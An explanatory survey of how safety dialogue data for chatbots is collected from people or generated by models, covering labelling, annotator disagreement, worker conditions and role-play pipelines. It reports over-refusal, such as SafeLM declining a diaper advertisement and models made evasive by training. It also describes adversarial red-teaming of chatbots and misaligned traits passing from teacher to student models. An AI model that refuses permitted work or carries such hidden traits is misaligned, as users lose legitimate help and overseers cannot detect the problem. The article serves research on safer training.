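# Synthetic versus human-annotated dialogue data for training safer conversational models

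## What synthetic and human-annotated dialogue data are

Dialogue data are the example conversations on which developers train a chatbot. In human-annotated dialogue, people, usually paid crowdworkers or contractors, wrote, rated or labelled the conversations. In synthetic dialogue, a language model wrote the turns, the labels or both. To train a chatbot that stays civil under abuse and declines dangerous requests, developers can use either kind or a mix. They have shifted heavily towards synthetic data since GPT-4 came out in 2023. In *Lecture 7* of a course on chatbot training, Lambert dates the shift to GPT-4 because earlier models could not write or judge training examples reliably.

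### From base model to chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text rather than responding to a user. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot built from the same base model, gave the name in a full sentence and added the dates of Bush's two terms. A base model also reproduces patterns in its training text, including abuse.

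Post-training is the set of stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of that response more probable. In the standard formula, only the response's tokens count towards the error that training reduces, while the prompt serves as context. This is useful for safety data because a model can learn from a calm reply to an insult without being trained to produce the insult. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, reports that roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations were used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Current systems often use millions of examples, part human and part synthetic.

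The next kind of data, preference data, consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled to show which response is better. In the older method, developers use these labels to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. If two responses score a and b, the probability that the first is preferred is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the probabilities fit the labels. Developers then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It uses the same formula but replaces each score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability before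 preference training.

People did most of this work at first. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that hired labelers wrote demonstrations and ranked model outputs to train InstructGPT. The labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Toxic output decreased only slightly, however, and OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better, so developers would have to train it to refuse some instructions.

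Safety examples enter here, as a small part of a much larger mixture. The Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for its open model Olmo 3, which has a 7-billion-parameter version, "Think", that writes out its reasoning before answering. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), about 90,000 of that version's 2.27 million prompts for supervised fine-tuning (4%) fall under safety, as do about 12,000 of the 200,000 in the preference stage (6%).

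Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tracked these models through their training stages with SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave real help with 39.0% of the requests, as judged by a language model. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9% for the Think model and 3.0% for the Instruct model, which answers directly. DPO raised the rate in both, and after reinforcement learning, the last stage, it was 7.6% for Think and 3.9% for Instruct. One variant went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general chat, and its rate rose from 39.0% to 55.7%. These figures fit OpenAI's old warning that a better chatbot is not automatically a safer one, but they do not isolate the effect of the safety examples, because the models differ in more than their safety data.

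### Prompt, response and label

A training example has up to three parts: a prompt, a response and a label. A person or a machine can supply each one. For example, a customer might write to a restaurant's chatbot, "Wrong order again. Are you stupid?" and the chatbot might reply, "Sorry, that's twice now. Send me the order number and I'll sort it out." The customer's message is the prompt and the chatbot's reply is the response. The label might be the single word "safe", or it might rank this reply above a sarcastic one.

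| | Prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | A contractor invents the insult | Another contractor writes the calm reply | A third marks the reply as safe |
| Human prompt, machine reply | A real customer typed the insult | A language model writes the reply | A person or a model checks it, or nobody does |
| Machine dialogue, human label | A model plays the angry customer | A model plays the chatbot | A contractor reads the exchange and marks the reply as safe |
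| All machine | A model plays the angry customer | A model plays the chatbot | Another model, or a fixed rule, supplies the verdict |

In role-play generation, a model plays characters described to it, often on both sides of the conversation. The generator, or teacher, is the model whose output becomes training data, and the student is the model trained on that data. Developers often choose a large, expensive teacher and a small, cheap student, though one model can fill both roles.

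The common labels "synthetic" and "human" obscure much of this. Lambert counts training data as synthetic if another AI model generated any part of it, which covers every row of the table except the first. A machine-written dialogue with a human label is both synthetic and human-annotated. A single example can also combine human and model text. The Think version of the Olmo 3 data uses about 83,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, but the responses come from the model DeepSeek R1, which also answered the safety prompts.

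Labels are the easiest part to overlook. Supervised fine-tuning data may have no visible labels, because developers keep the examples that pass a check and drop the others. In the preference data for Olmo 3 Think, a rule replaces the judge. The preferred response always comes from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. This rule is sensible for mathematics, where the larger model is usually right. But for a dangerous request, the larger model's answer is not necessarily safer, and the rule could even favor a harmful answer because it is more competent.

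It is uncertain whether this explains the rise in unsafe answers after DPO, but there is other evidence of problems in the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examined Dolci, the open data collection used to train Olmo 3, and found several samples that train a model to comply with unsafe requests. In its tests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) also worsened with DPO training.

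### Why the choice of source matters

The most obvious reason to use a model instead of human annotators is cost. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. He also reports a rule of thumb from early debates in the field that human data are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic preference data have little noise but more bias. Collecting more human labels helps to average out random mistakes, but a model tends to repeat the same mistake, so collecting more of its labels will not remove it.

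It is harder to say which kind of data better covers the situations that matter for safety. Some of the most important are rare in ordinary chat logs, such as a user hinting at self-harm or working towards a dangerous request over twenty turns. Developers can generate a thousand versions of such a scene in an afternoon. But language models tend to produce typical text and under-represent edge cases, as Barolo points out, so only a few dozen of those versions may be meaningfully different. A generator with safety training may also tone down abusive messages or refuse to write them.

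When people produce the data, someone has to write the insults and threats, and someone has to read them all day to grade them. OpenAI screened its labelers for how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts, which improves the labels but does not reduce the labelers' exposure to abusive content. Role-play generation spares the writers, but it spares the graders only if a machine also supplies the labels.

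The least visible difference between the two kinds of data is what they teach a model unintentionally. Human labels reflect the annotators' outlook, and OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT leaned towards the cultural values of English speakers. Synthetic data can contain accidental patterns from the way it was made. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, describes safety data in which short requests such as "Write..." or "Explain..." were paired almost only with refusals. A model trained on this data could easily learn to treat short requests as dangerous, so the developers had a model rewrite some of the harmful prompts as harmless requests with the same wording pattern and added them to the data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar over-refusal by SafeLM, a model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. It declined to help design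 a diaper advertisement on the grounds that it would not assist with children's products.

A model that generates training data can pass on traits that have no visible connection to the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, they trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred owls, and the students came to prefer owls too. A teacher can pass on misaligned behaviour in the same way, which is a concern for safety data because reading the examples would not reveal the problem.

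### Clean data, safer models and lasting safety

Claims that one kind of data is "safer" run together three separate questions.

Developers can check whether dialogue data is clean by examining the text before they train a model on it. Mostly they look for toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language. In practice, what counts as toxic depends on the chosen safety classifier, a model that rates how toxic or unsafe a text is. A general language model that does this rating from written instructions is usually called an LLM judge. Both safety classifiers and LLM judges make errors. Developers of role-play data also check persona consistency, or faithfulness, which is the degree to which a speaker's turns do not contradict the speaker's description. For example, a character described as a vegetarian should not order a steak.

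To test whether the student model is safer, researchers send it insults or harmful requests, count the bad answers, and compare that number with the same model's before training or after training on other data. They also need to send it harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Chatbots rarely stay as their developers released them. The restaurant, for example, might train its copy further on old orders and menus. Such training on ordinary data, with no harmful content or intent, is called benign fine-tuning, and it can still weaken safety behaviour. Much of it uses LoRA, a method that takes relatively little computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin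 grids, which are larger at higher ranks, and adds their product to the original grid. At rank 8, the thin grids measure 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 and hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as full fine-tuning adjusts.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the project that produced SafeLM, researchers graded pretraining text for safety and trained one model on only the safest grade. Harmful requests succeeded more often against that model than against one trained on the raw, unfiltered text. Keeping some of the unsafe material, rephrased to handle it responsibly, lowered the success rate of attacks from 38.8% with raw data to 33.6%. The researchers measured these rates after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, so the figures reflect both how safe the models were and how well that safety lasted.

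The restaurant exchange suggests why this can happen in dialogue too. A developer who deletes every conversation containing an insult will get an excellent toxicity score but will also delete the calm replies, leaving the student model no examples of how to answer an angry customer. However, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining data did produce models that lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. It explains that such facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove them. Rudeness and a willingness to help with anything do not come from such a small set of documents.

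## Collecting and labelling dialogue with people

A developer who wants a chatbot to answer angry customers calmly needs examples of calm answers. Before language models could write them, paid workers usually did, following a page of instructions. The procedure starts with a definition of harm and ends with an audit of the finished labels, and decisions at each step affect what a chatbot can learn from the data.

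### From harm policy to audit

The developer first writes a harm policy, the rules workers use to decide what counts as unsafe. It can be one line long. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, defined an offensive message as one that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance, and left the rest to the workers' judgment. Google wrote longer rules for its chatbot LaMDA. According to *LaMDA* (2022), workers could look up a section on unsafe utterances and pick a reason for each label from a menu. Longer rules should make labels more consistent, though partly by replacing the workers' sense of harm with the company's.

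Even long rules don't cover every case. In 2022, a worker in Kenya labelling text for OpenAI asked whether to mark a story as sexual violence when a character's consent was unclear. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2023) found no reply in the project's documents.

Researchers can recruit large numbers of anonymous workers through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and they often admit only workers whose clients have approved nearly all their past work. Other firms recruit experts. Mercor, a San Francisco company, pays doctors and lawyers to train AI, as Axios reported in *New gig alert* (2025).

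The workers then talk to each other or to a model. For safety data, the developer usually asks them to provoke the model. Google asked LaMDA's workers to hold conversations of five to ten exchanges, be "as creatively provocative as possible" and mark each unsafe reply with a thumbs-down. Some projects also have workers write the reply the chatbot should have given. Without these replies, the data can train a safety classifier but contain no good examples for a chatbot to imitate.

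Other workers check the labels, and a majority vote or a senior annotator settles disputes. Developers often publish the rate at which annotators agree, but the raw percentage can make the labels look more reliable than they are. Two annotators who each mark 90% of messages as safe at random will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this chance agreement with the formula (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). If two annotators who also marked 90% of messages as safe agreed on 88% of messages, their kappa would be 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33.

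The last step is an audit. Senior workers re-examine a sample, or the developer mixes in questions with obvious answers and discards the work of anyone who fails them.

### Five designs and their successors

Persona-Chat, the oldest of the influential designs, has no safety labels. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built it for *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) because they wanted chatbots that kept to one personality. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, and a second group rephrased them so that a model could not succeed by matching words. For example, "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona and asked them to get to know each other. In an early trial people talked too much about themselves, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions.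 The corpus has 10,907 dialogues and 162,064 utterances. It can teach a model small talk but not much about abuse, since the workers had no reason to be rude.

*A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (2024) describes an extension for evaluation that adds 100 personas and 1,015 dialogues. Google's Synthetic-Persona-Chat (2023) keeps the persona format, but a language model writes both speakers' lines.

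Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and asked workers to write messages that they themselves found offensive but the classifier passed as safe. After every 1,000 successes, the researchers retrained the classifier and started a new round. Workers could score up to five points per round, and their average fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. When the researchers let them reply within a conversation, the average rose to 2.89, because context made new kinds of insult possible. For example, when one speaker mentioned a love of reading, the worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count".

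The contest led workers to write insults with less profanity, which appeared in 1% to 3% of them, compared with about 18% when there was no classifier to beat. It also produced a classifier that was harder to fool. On contest messages, the classifier trained on all three rounds had an F1 score of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary insults. F1 combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are actually offensive. However, training on contest messages lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

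Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, built directly on this work but had workers test the chatbots themselves instead of a classifier, which only recognises abuse. In each 14-turn conversation of their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue corpus, a worker tried to goad a bot into an unsafe reply and labelled every reply it gave. If a reply was unsafe, the worker also guessed how much of the population would object: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or more than half. Three other annotators then checked the labels. The corpus has 5,784 dialogues containing 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and humans wrote two thirds of those.

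Workers in this project did not write better replies. When the resulting classifier detected a problem, the bot either apologised that it was not sure what to say or proposed a new topic from a list of 1,087. Neither response would help the restaurant's angry customer much. Researchers have since trained on the corpus directly, as *Learn What NOT to Learn* (2023) did with a small version of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. Google's instructions for LaMDA follow much the same plan.

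In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected preference data by having workers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers chose the better reply when seeking help and the worse one when trying to provoke harm. The first round yielded about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, or roughly 0.26 after correcting for the 50% agreement expected by chance. Choosing the worse reply marks what to avoid but doesn't show what an excellent answer looks like, and the trained models tended to be evasive. By the end of 2022, Anthropic had introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments based on written principles.

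ProsocialDialog (Kim et al., 2022) contains about 58,000 dialogues and 331,000 utterances. GPT-3 generated the problematic turns, and crowdworkers wrote constructive replies to them, guided by short social norms called rules of thumb. Some of the same researchers later trained a chatbot, Cosmo, on ProsocialDialog and SODA, a far larger set of dialogues generated entirely by a model.

Companies with a popular chatbot can also use real conversations instead of invented ones. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI, under that codename, pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The raters look for flattery and for replies that present ChatGPT as human, among other things. Real users bring needs and phrasings that a crowdworker might never think of, but their conversations also contain private information. OpenAI first runs a filter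 to remove personal information, though Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the company itself says the filter can miss some. Anthropic also has people review conversations from users who opt in.

### What a majority vote discards

All these designs require a judgment of what is safe, and even careful readers disagree about that. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) at Google built the DICES dataset to study this disagreement. They took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot and collected far more ratings than usual. For one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. For the other, raters in the United States and India gave each of 990 conversations about 60 to 70 ratings. The dataset includes every individual rating, along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity.

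With so many raters per conversation, researchers can test whether demographic groups rate conversations differently. Homan and colleagues (2023) used a statistical model of the ratings and found that they do, often in ways that are hidden when categories are examined one at a time. Ethnicity and gender interacted strongly, especially among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded most strongly to how severe the harm in a conversation was.

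A majority vote removes differences between groups of raters from the labels. Suppose four fifths of the raters belong to one group and one fifth to another, and that 30% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller group find a reply unsafe. Overall, 40% of raters find it unsafe (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8). A large panel will label the reply "safe", and the label won't show that most of the smaller group disagreed. A panel of three drawn at random from this pool will label it "unsafe" about 35% of the time, so with the usual small panels the label depends partly on which raters are chosen.

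A developer can keep the split instead, for example by training a classifier to predict that 40% of people would object. Xu and colleagues tried a cheaper version of this by asking what share of the population would mind, but each answer is one worker's guess about other people. A drawback of keeping every vote is that some votes are worthless. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reports that a contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing responses at random or picking the worst on purpose. Sabotage and sincere dissent can look identical in a table of labels. Repeated ratings help to separate them, since a careless rater will tend to disagree with everyone, while a minority view will recur among people who share it. But repeated ratings also multiply the cost, so most projects settle for a few labels per item.

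### Costs to workers

Perrigo documented how bad conditions can be for people who label data for safety. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm, whose staff in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages were not dialogues, but the labels trained a detector that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. About three dozen people did the work, for take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Three workers said Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, some longer than 1,000 words. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read.

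Sama disputed several of these points. It said the quota was 70 passages and the pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the rate OpenAI paid also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Workers called the counselling rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

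The end of the contract also hurt the workers. Sama withdrew in February 2022, eight months early, and most of them moved to jobs without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, while others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that the work had been a way to provide for their families. Having a model read the passages instead would therefore spare people the exposure but also take away their wages.

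Pay now varies widely. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that some assignments for Project Lily pay more than $50 an hour. Better-paid work can still be insecure. According to a WIRED report excerpted on Slashdot, internal documents suggest that GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, has used their ratings to train a system that could replace them.

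### When human data are partly synthetic

Some datasets mix human and machine text deliberately. A bot wrote half the turns in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and a model wrote both candidate replies in Anthropic's comparisons. Developers know that a machine wrote this text, but they don't know when a worker secretly pastes the task into a chatbot.

Cox's report of September 2026 describes AI use among OpenAI's contractors. Cox interviewed three of them and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that a project can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said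 that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts show that dismissals happen, but they give no rate and don't include undetected cases.

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise texts, and estimated from keystrokes and a trained classifier that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and logged participants' copying, pasting and typing. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk of using a language model, with about 50 people in each group. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also shared closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Neither task was dialogue labelling, but the gap between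 the two platforms suggests that a developer's choice of platform can matter more than instructions against using language models.

Suspected AI answers in Xu and Malkin's survey had a median length of 31 words, against 12 for the others, and were more similar to one another in meaning. If workers used AI to write a safety corpus, it would be as narrow as synthetic data but have no record of which model produced it. Researchers who compared it with openly synthetic data could then find little difference because AI had written both.

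AI-written text gets into crowdsourced datasets. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Most of these researchers threw the answers out, but 13.6% kept them with no special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer the survey itself.

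### How far detection can be trusted

Reviewers on OpenAI's projects may not use AI detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell contractors which signs they noticed, since that would help people hide their use of AI. The rule makes sense for the auditor, but an honest contractor who was wrongly suspected would struggle to defend themselves.

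Fast completion is a doubtful sign of AI use. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, nearly two thirds of the researchers who had noticed AI use named unusually fast completion as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, the suspected AI users were, if anything, slower, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Behaviour in the browser is better evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, and people who had pasted something for every open question. They also flagged anyone who admitted to using AI. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% admitted it, and the paste rules had already caught nine in ten of them. On Prolific, nobody admitted it, including those the rules had flagged. Two human readers, judging by the text alone, mostly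 agreed with the flags but missed 11 of the people the rules had caught. Xu and Malkin could not establish who had really used AI, so these results show only how well the methods agree with one another, not whether they are right.

Even with pasting blocked, at least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk appeared to use AI, some apparently by disabling the survey's tracking code. In addition, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as just "yes" to an open question.

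Even a good detector would make many false accusations where cheating is rare. If 80 of 1,000 workers used AI, a detector that catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of honest workers would flag 72 AI users and 46 honest workers, so about four in ten accusations would be false. If 837 of the 1,000 used AI, about one in a hundred accusations would be false.

All these methods also depend on text, but a safety label is a single click. A worker can ask a chatbot which of two replies is safer and click its answer without pasting anything, and the developer would see what looks like an ordinary human label.

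## Generating role-play dialogue with language models

Developers can also have a language model write the dialogue openly, so that they at least know which model wrote it. Most role-play generation follows some version of this loop:

1. Collect seeds, which are short descriptions of people or situations.
2. Have a model expand them into a larger and more varied set.
3. Build speakers from the descriptions and pair them up.
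4. Have a model write conversations for each pair.
5. Score the conversations, drop the failures and keep the best.
6. Add the best ones to the examples in the prompt and return to step 4.

For the restaurant's chatbot, a seed might be a customer whose order has been wrong twice. Expansion could add a customer with a nut allergy, one who is drunk and one who wants the driver's home address. The other speaker would always be the chatbot.

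### The Synthetic-Persona-Chat pipeline

In *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used every step of this loop to build Synthetic-Persona-Chat. They started with the 4,723 persona sentences in Persona-Chat, and a 24-billion-parameter model did the writing and most of the checking.

To expand the set of persona sentences, the researchers first grouped sentences with similar meanings, such as "I am a doctor" and "I am a truck driver". They showed the model three sentences from a group and asked what question they answered, in this case "What is your job?" Then they showed it five of these questions at a time and asked for more, which produced new topics such as hair colour and favourite songs. This gave 188 questions. For each new persona sentence, the model received five existing sentences and one question,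 and answered in character. A program discarded answers that were too similar to existing sentences. The set grew to 10,371 sentences. Without the questions, the method produced 20% fewer new sentences, and 50% fewer when the starting sentences came from Wikipedia contributors' pages.

Each profile consisted of five sentences drawn at random, which could contradict each other, so the program tested each candidate sentence before adding it. The language model wrote the opposite of every sentence already in the profile. A separate model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, then checked whether the candidate implied any of these opposites. If the profile contained "I am a vegetarian", "I love steak" would fail. The researchers then paired profiles that had several topics in common, expecting such people to have more to talk about. This pairing suits small talk but not a conversation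 between an angry customer and a chatbot.

To generate a conversation, the model received five example conversations with their profiles, followed by the profiles of the new pair. The prompt asked for a natural conversation of six or seven turns that did not copy the profiles. The model wrote several candidates, then acted as a set of critics by judging them under different prompts.

The faithfulness critic looked for contradictions between the conversation and the profiles, guided by a few examples that people had chosen. The toxicity critic answered the question "Is this conversation toxic? Why?" The program dropped candidates that failed either check. Quality critics compared the rest in pairs on depth, coherence, consistency, diversity and likeability. In a test on conversations that people had rated, these critics picked the better of two 84% to 96% of the time. The candidate with the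 most votes joined the pool of examples for the next round, and the researchers ran three rounds.

One pair of personas shows how the generator uses a profile. The researchers took this pair from Persona-Chat to compare human and synthetic conversations, so they did not put it through the expansion and pairing steps. One speaker is a second-year medical student, a Hindu living in Louisiana, who loves old movies and whose mother is the family's best baker. The other is "a closet cannibal" who lives on an island, fishes, builds boats at weekends and has a dog named Bob.

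In the synthetic conversation, the islander talks about grilling mahi-mahi and tuna, then assures the student several times that they will be a great doctor, and the student says thank you. In the other conversation, the student calls medical school "really stressful", the islander remarks on the expense, and they go on to discuss baking, old movies and boats, which the islander first misspells as "bots". The researchers' example does not label the two conversations, but the misspelling means people almost certainly wrote the second. The human-written conversation touches on six of the nine persona sentences and the synthetic one on four, and neither mentions cannibalism.

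Jandaghi and colleagues define a conversation as faithful if P(s | conversation) ≥ P(s) for every persona sentence s, where P is the probability that a chosen model assigns to the sentence being true of the speaker. Never mentioning a trait does not make it less probable, so bland conversations pass easily. The examples for the faithfulness critic were also lenient. In one, a speaker claims the other's favourite book, twin brother and short stature as their own. The explanation given is that this contradicts nothing because both speakers could be short. In safety data, a similar swap could make the chatbot show the bad temper meant for the customer.

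After generating the conversations, the researchers removed those that an outside classifier rated strongly toxic, including one in which a restaurant worker called the boss "a real jerk". Developers of safety data would instead need to score the chatbot's turns separately and allow the customer to be rude.

### Starting from facts, goals or principles

In *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) started from everyday facts instead of personas, because GPT-3.5 wrote dull conversations when it had no context. The facts came from a database of linked events, where one entry records that a person needs to take the first step to move a step closer to a goal. A program turned this entry into two sentences about someone called Madeleine. GPT-3.5 expanded them into a very short story in which a coach encourages her, then wrote the whole conversation between Madeleine and the coach in one pass.

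The researchers generated 2.2 million conversations this way and kept 68.9% of them. They removed 11.3% for having more than two speakers and 5.6% for having a speaker who was not human. Safety filters removed another 4.3% because someone needed to intervene, usually in a crime or an emergency, and about 1% for violent, hateful or sexual content. For a safety corpus, it would be better to keep many of the conversations that the safety filters removed and add a good reply.

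*LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024) simulated a person using a chatbot. One model, the inquirer, received a persona (age group, gender, race, education and whether English was their first language) and a goal, such as solving a mathematics problem. The inquirer wrote a message in quotation marks, and a program extracted it and passed it to the chatbot. The program then returned the chatbot's answer and asked the inquirer to continue, or to output a stop word if it had reached the goal. Adding the persona details roughly doubled the variety of words in the inquirer's messages, from 0.28 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means that no word repeats.

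*DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a similar arrangement but starts from a real user's first message. It takes these messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations and has a model identify the topic. A simulated user, called the inquirer, and a responder then take turns, up to a limit of 6 or 12. After the opening message, the simulated user has to continue without further human input.

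In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model revise its own replies. They gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts intended to elicit harmful replies. In their example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's reply recommended an app. The researchers then instructed the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and its critique identified the invasion of privacy. Next they told it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble. The training example kept only the original request and the revised reply.

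Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, each consisting of an instruction to critique a reply and an instruction to revise it, and drew one at random for each revision. They used 182,831 prompts, 42,496 written by crowdworkers and the rest by a model. With four revisions per prompt, this produced about 730,000 revised replies. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. Large models did about as well when told to revise without a critique, so the method may not depend on accurate critiques. It supplies better replies, which workers did not write when they provoked a chatbot for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue corpus.

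### One model or two, all at once or turn by turn

A model that writes a whole conversation in one pass has access to both speakers' profiles and can plan where the conversation goes. This takes little compute and keeps the plot coherent, but one speaker can know things that the other has not said, or take on the other's traits. In turn-by-turn generation, each speaker can have private instructions, so the chatbot must infer from the messages that a customer is angry, as it would in real use. A developer can also have the student model play the chatbot and collect its actual mistakes, which a single model writing both sides would have to invent.

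Giving the two speakers separate instructions matters more than using a separate model for each. In one test, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play both sides under different prompts. The choice of model for the user also matters. Tamoyan and colleagues showed people a real and a simulated conversation side by side and asked which was simulated. People would fail to identify a perfect imitation 50% of the time. They failed 44% of the time when Mixtral played the user, but only 22.5% of the time with Vicuna.

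Turn-by-turn generation takes more compute because the models process the conversation again at every turn, which adds up to 6,600 tokens of history for twelve turns of 100 tokens each. It also creates more opportunities for failure. In Tamoyan and colleagues' experiment, Vicuna often slipped out of its role and answered its own question (a 69% failure rate, compared with about 5% for GPT-4). GPT-4 more often wrote several messages at once (39%).

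Longer conversations are harder to keep realistic. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a conversation seemed to involve an AI-written user. With Llama 3.1 8B as the user, 73% of conversations passed at 6 turns but only 27% at 12. With GPT-4o as the user, the pass rate fell by just six percentage points. This is a serious limitation for smaller generators, since some safety problems develop over many turns.

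### Speakers that models won't play well

Safety training data needs dialogue from hostile speakers, but models with safety training often refuse to write it. *ToxiLab* (2024) measured how often open models produced valid examples of hateful text and of political text about public figures. The examples were single statements, not dialogues, and the models date from 2022 to 2024.

| Model | Political text | Hateful text |
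|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Vicuna 13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| Llama 2 13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| Falcon 7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Bloom 7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma 7B | at least 50% | refused |

Llama 2 13B did as well as Mistral on political text but almost always failed on hateful text, which suggests that it was refusing the task rather than lacking the ability. But the success rate counts only valid examples, so garbled or harmless output can also lower it.

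*ToxiLab*'s remedy was to fine-tune the generator on real harmful text. After Mistral was fine-tuned on hate speech alone, a hate-speech classifier trained on its output had an F1 score of 0.590, down from 0.608. Fine-tuning on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text raised the score to 0.672, slightly above the 0.628 achieved with text from GPT-4. For self-harm, which was not in the mixture, the score fell from 0.560 to 0.541. The fine-tuned models also repeated themselves, and one output read, "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

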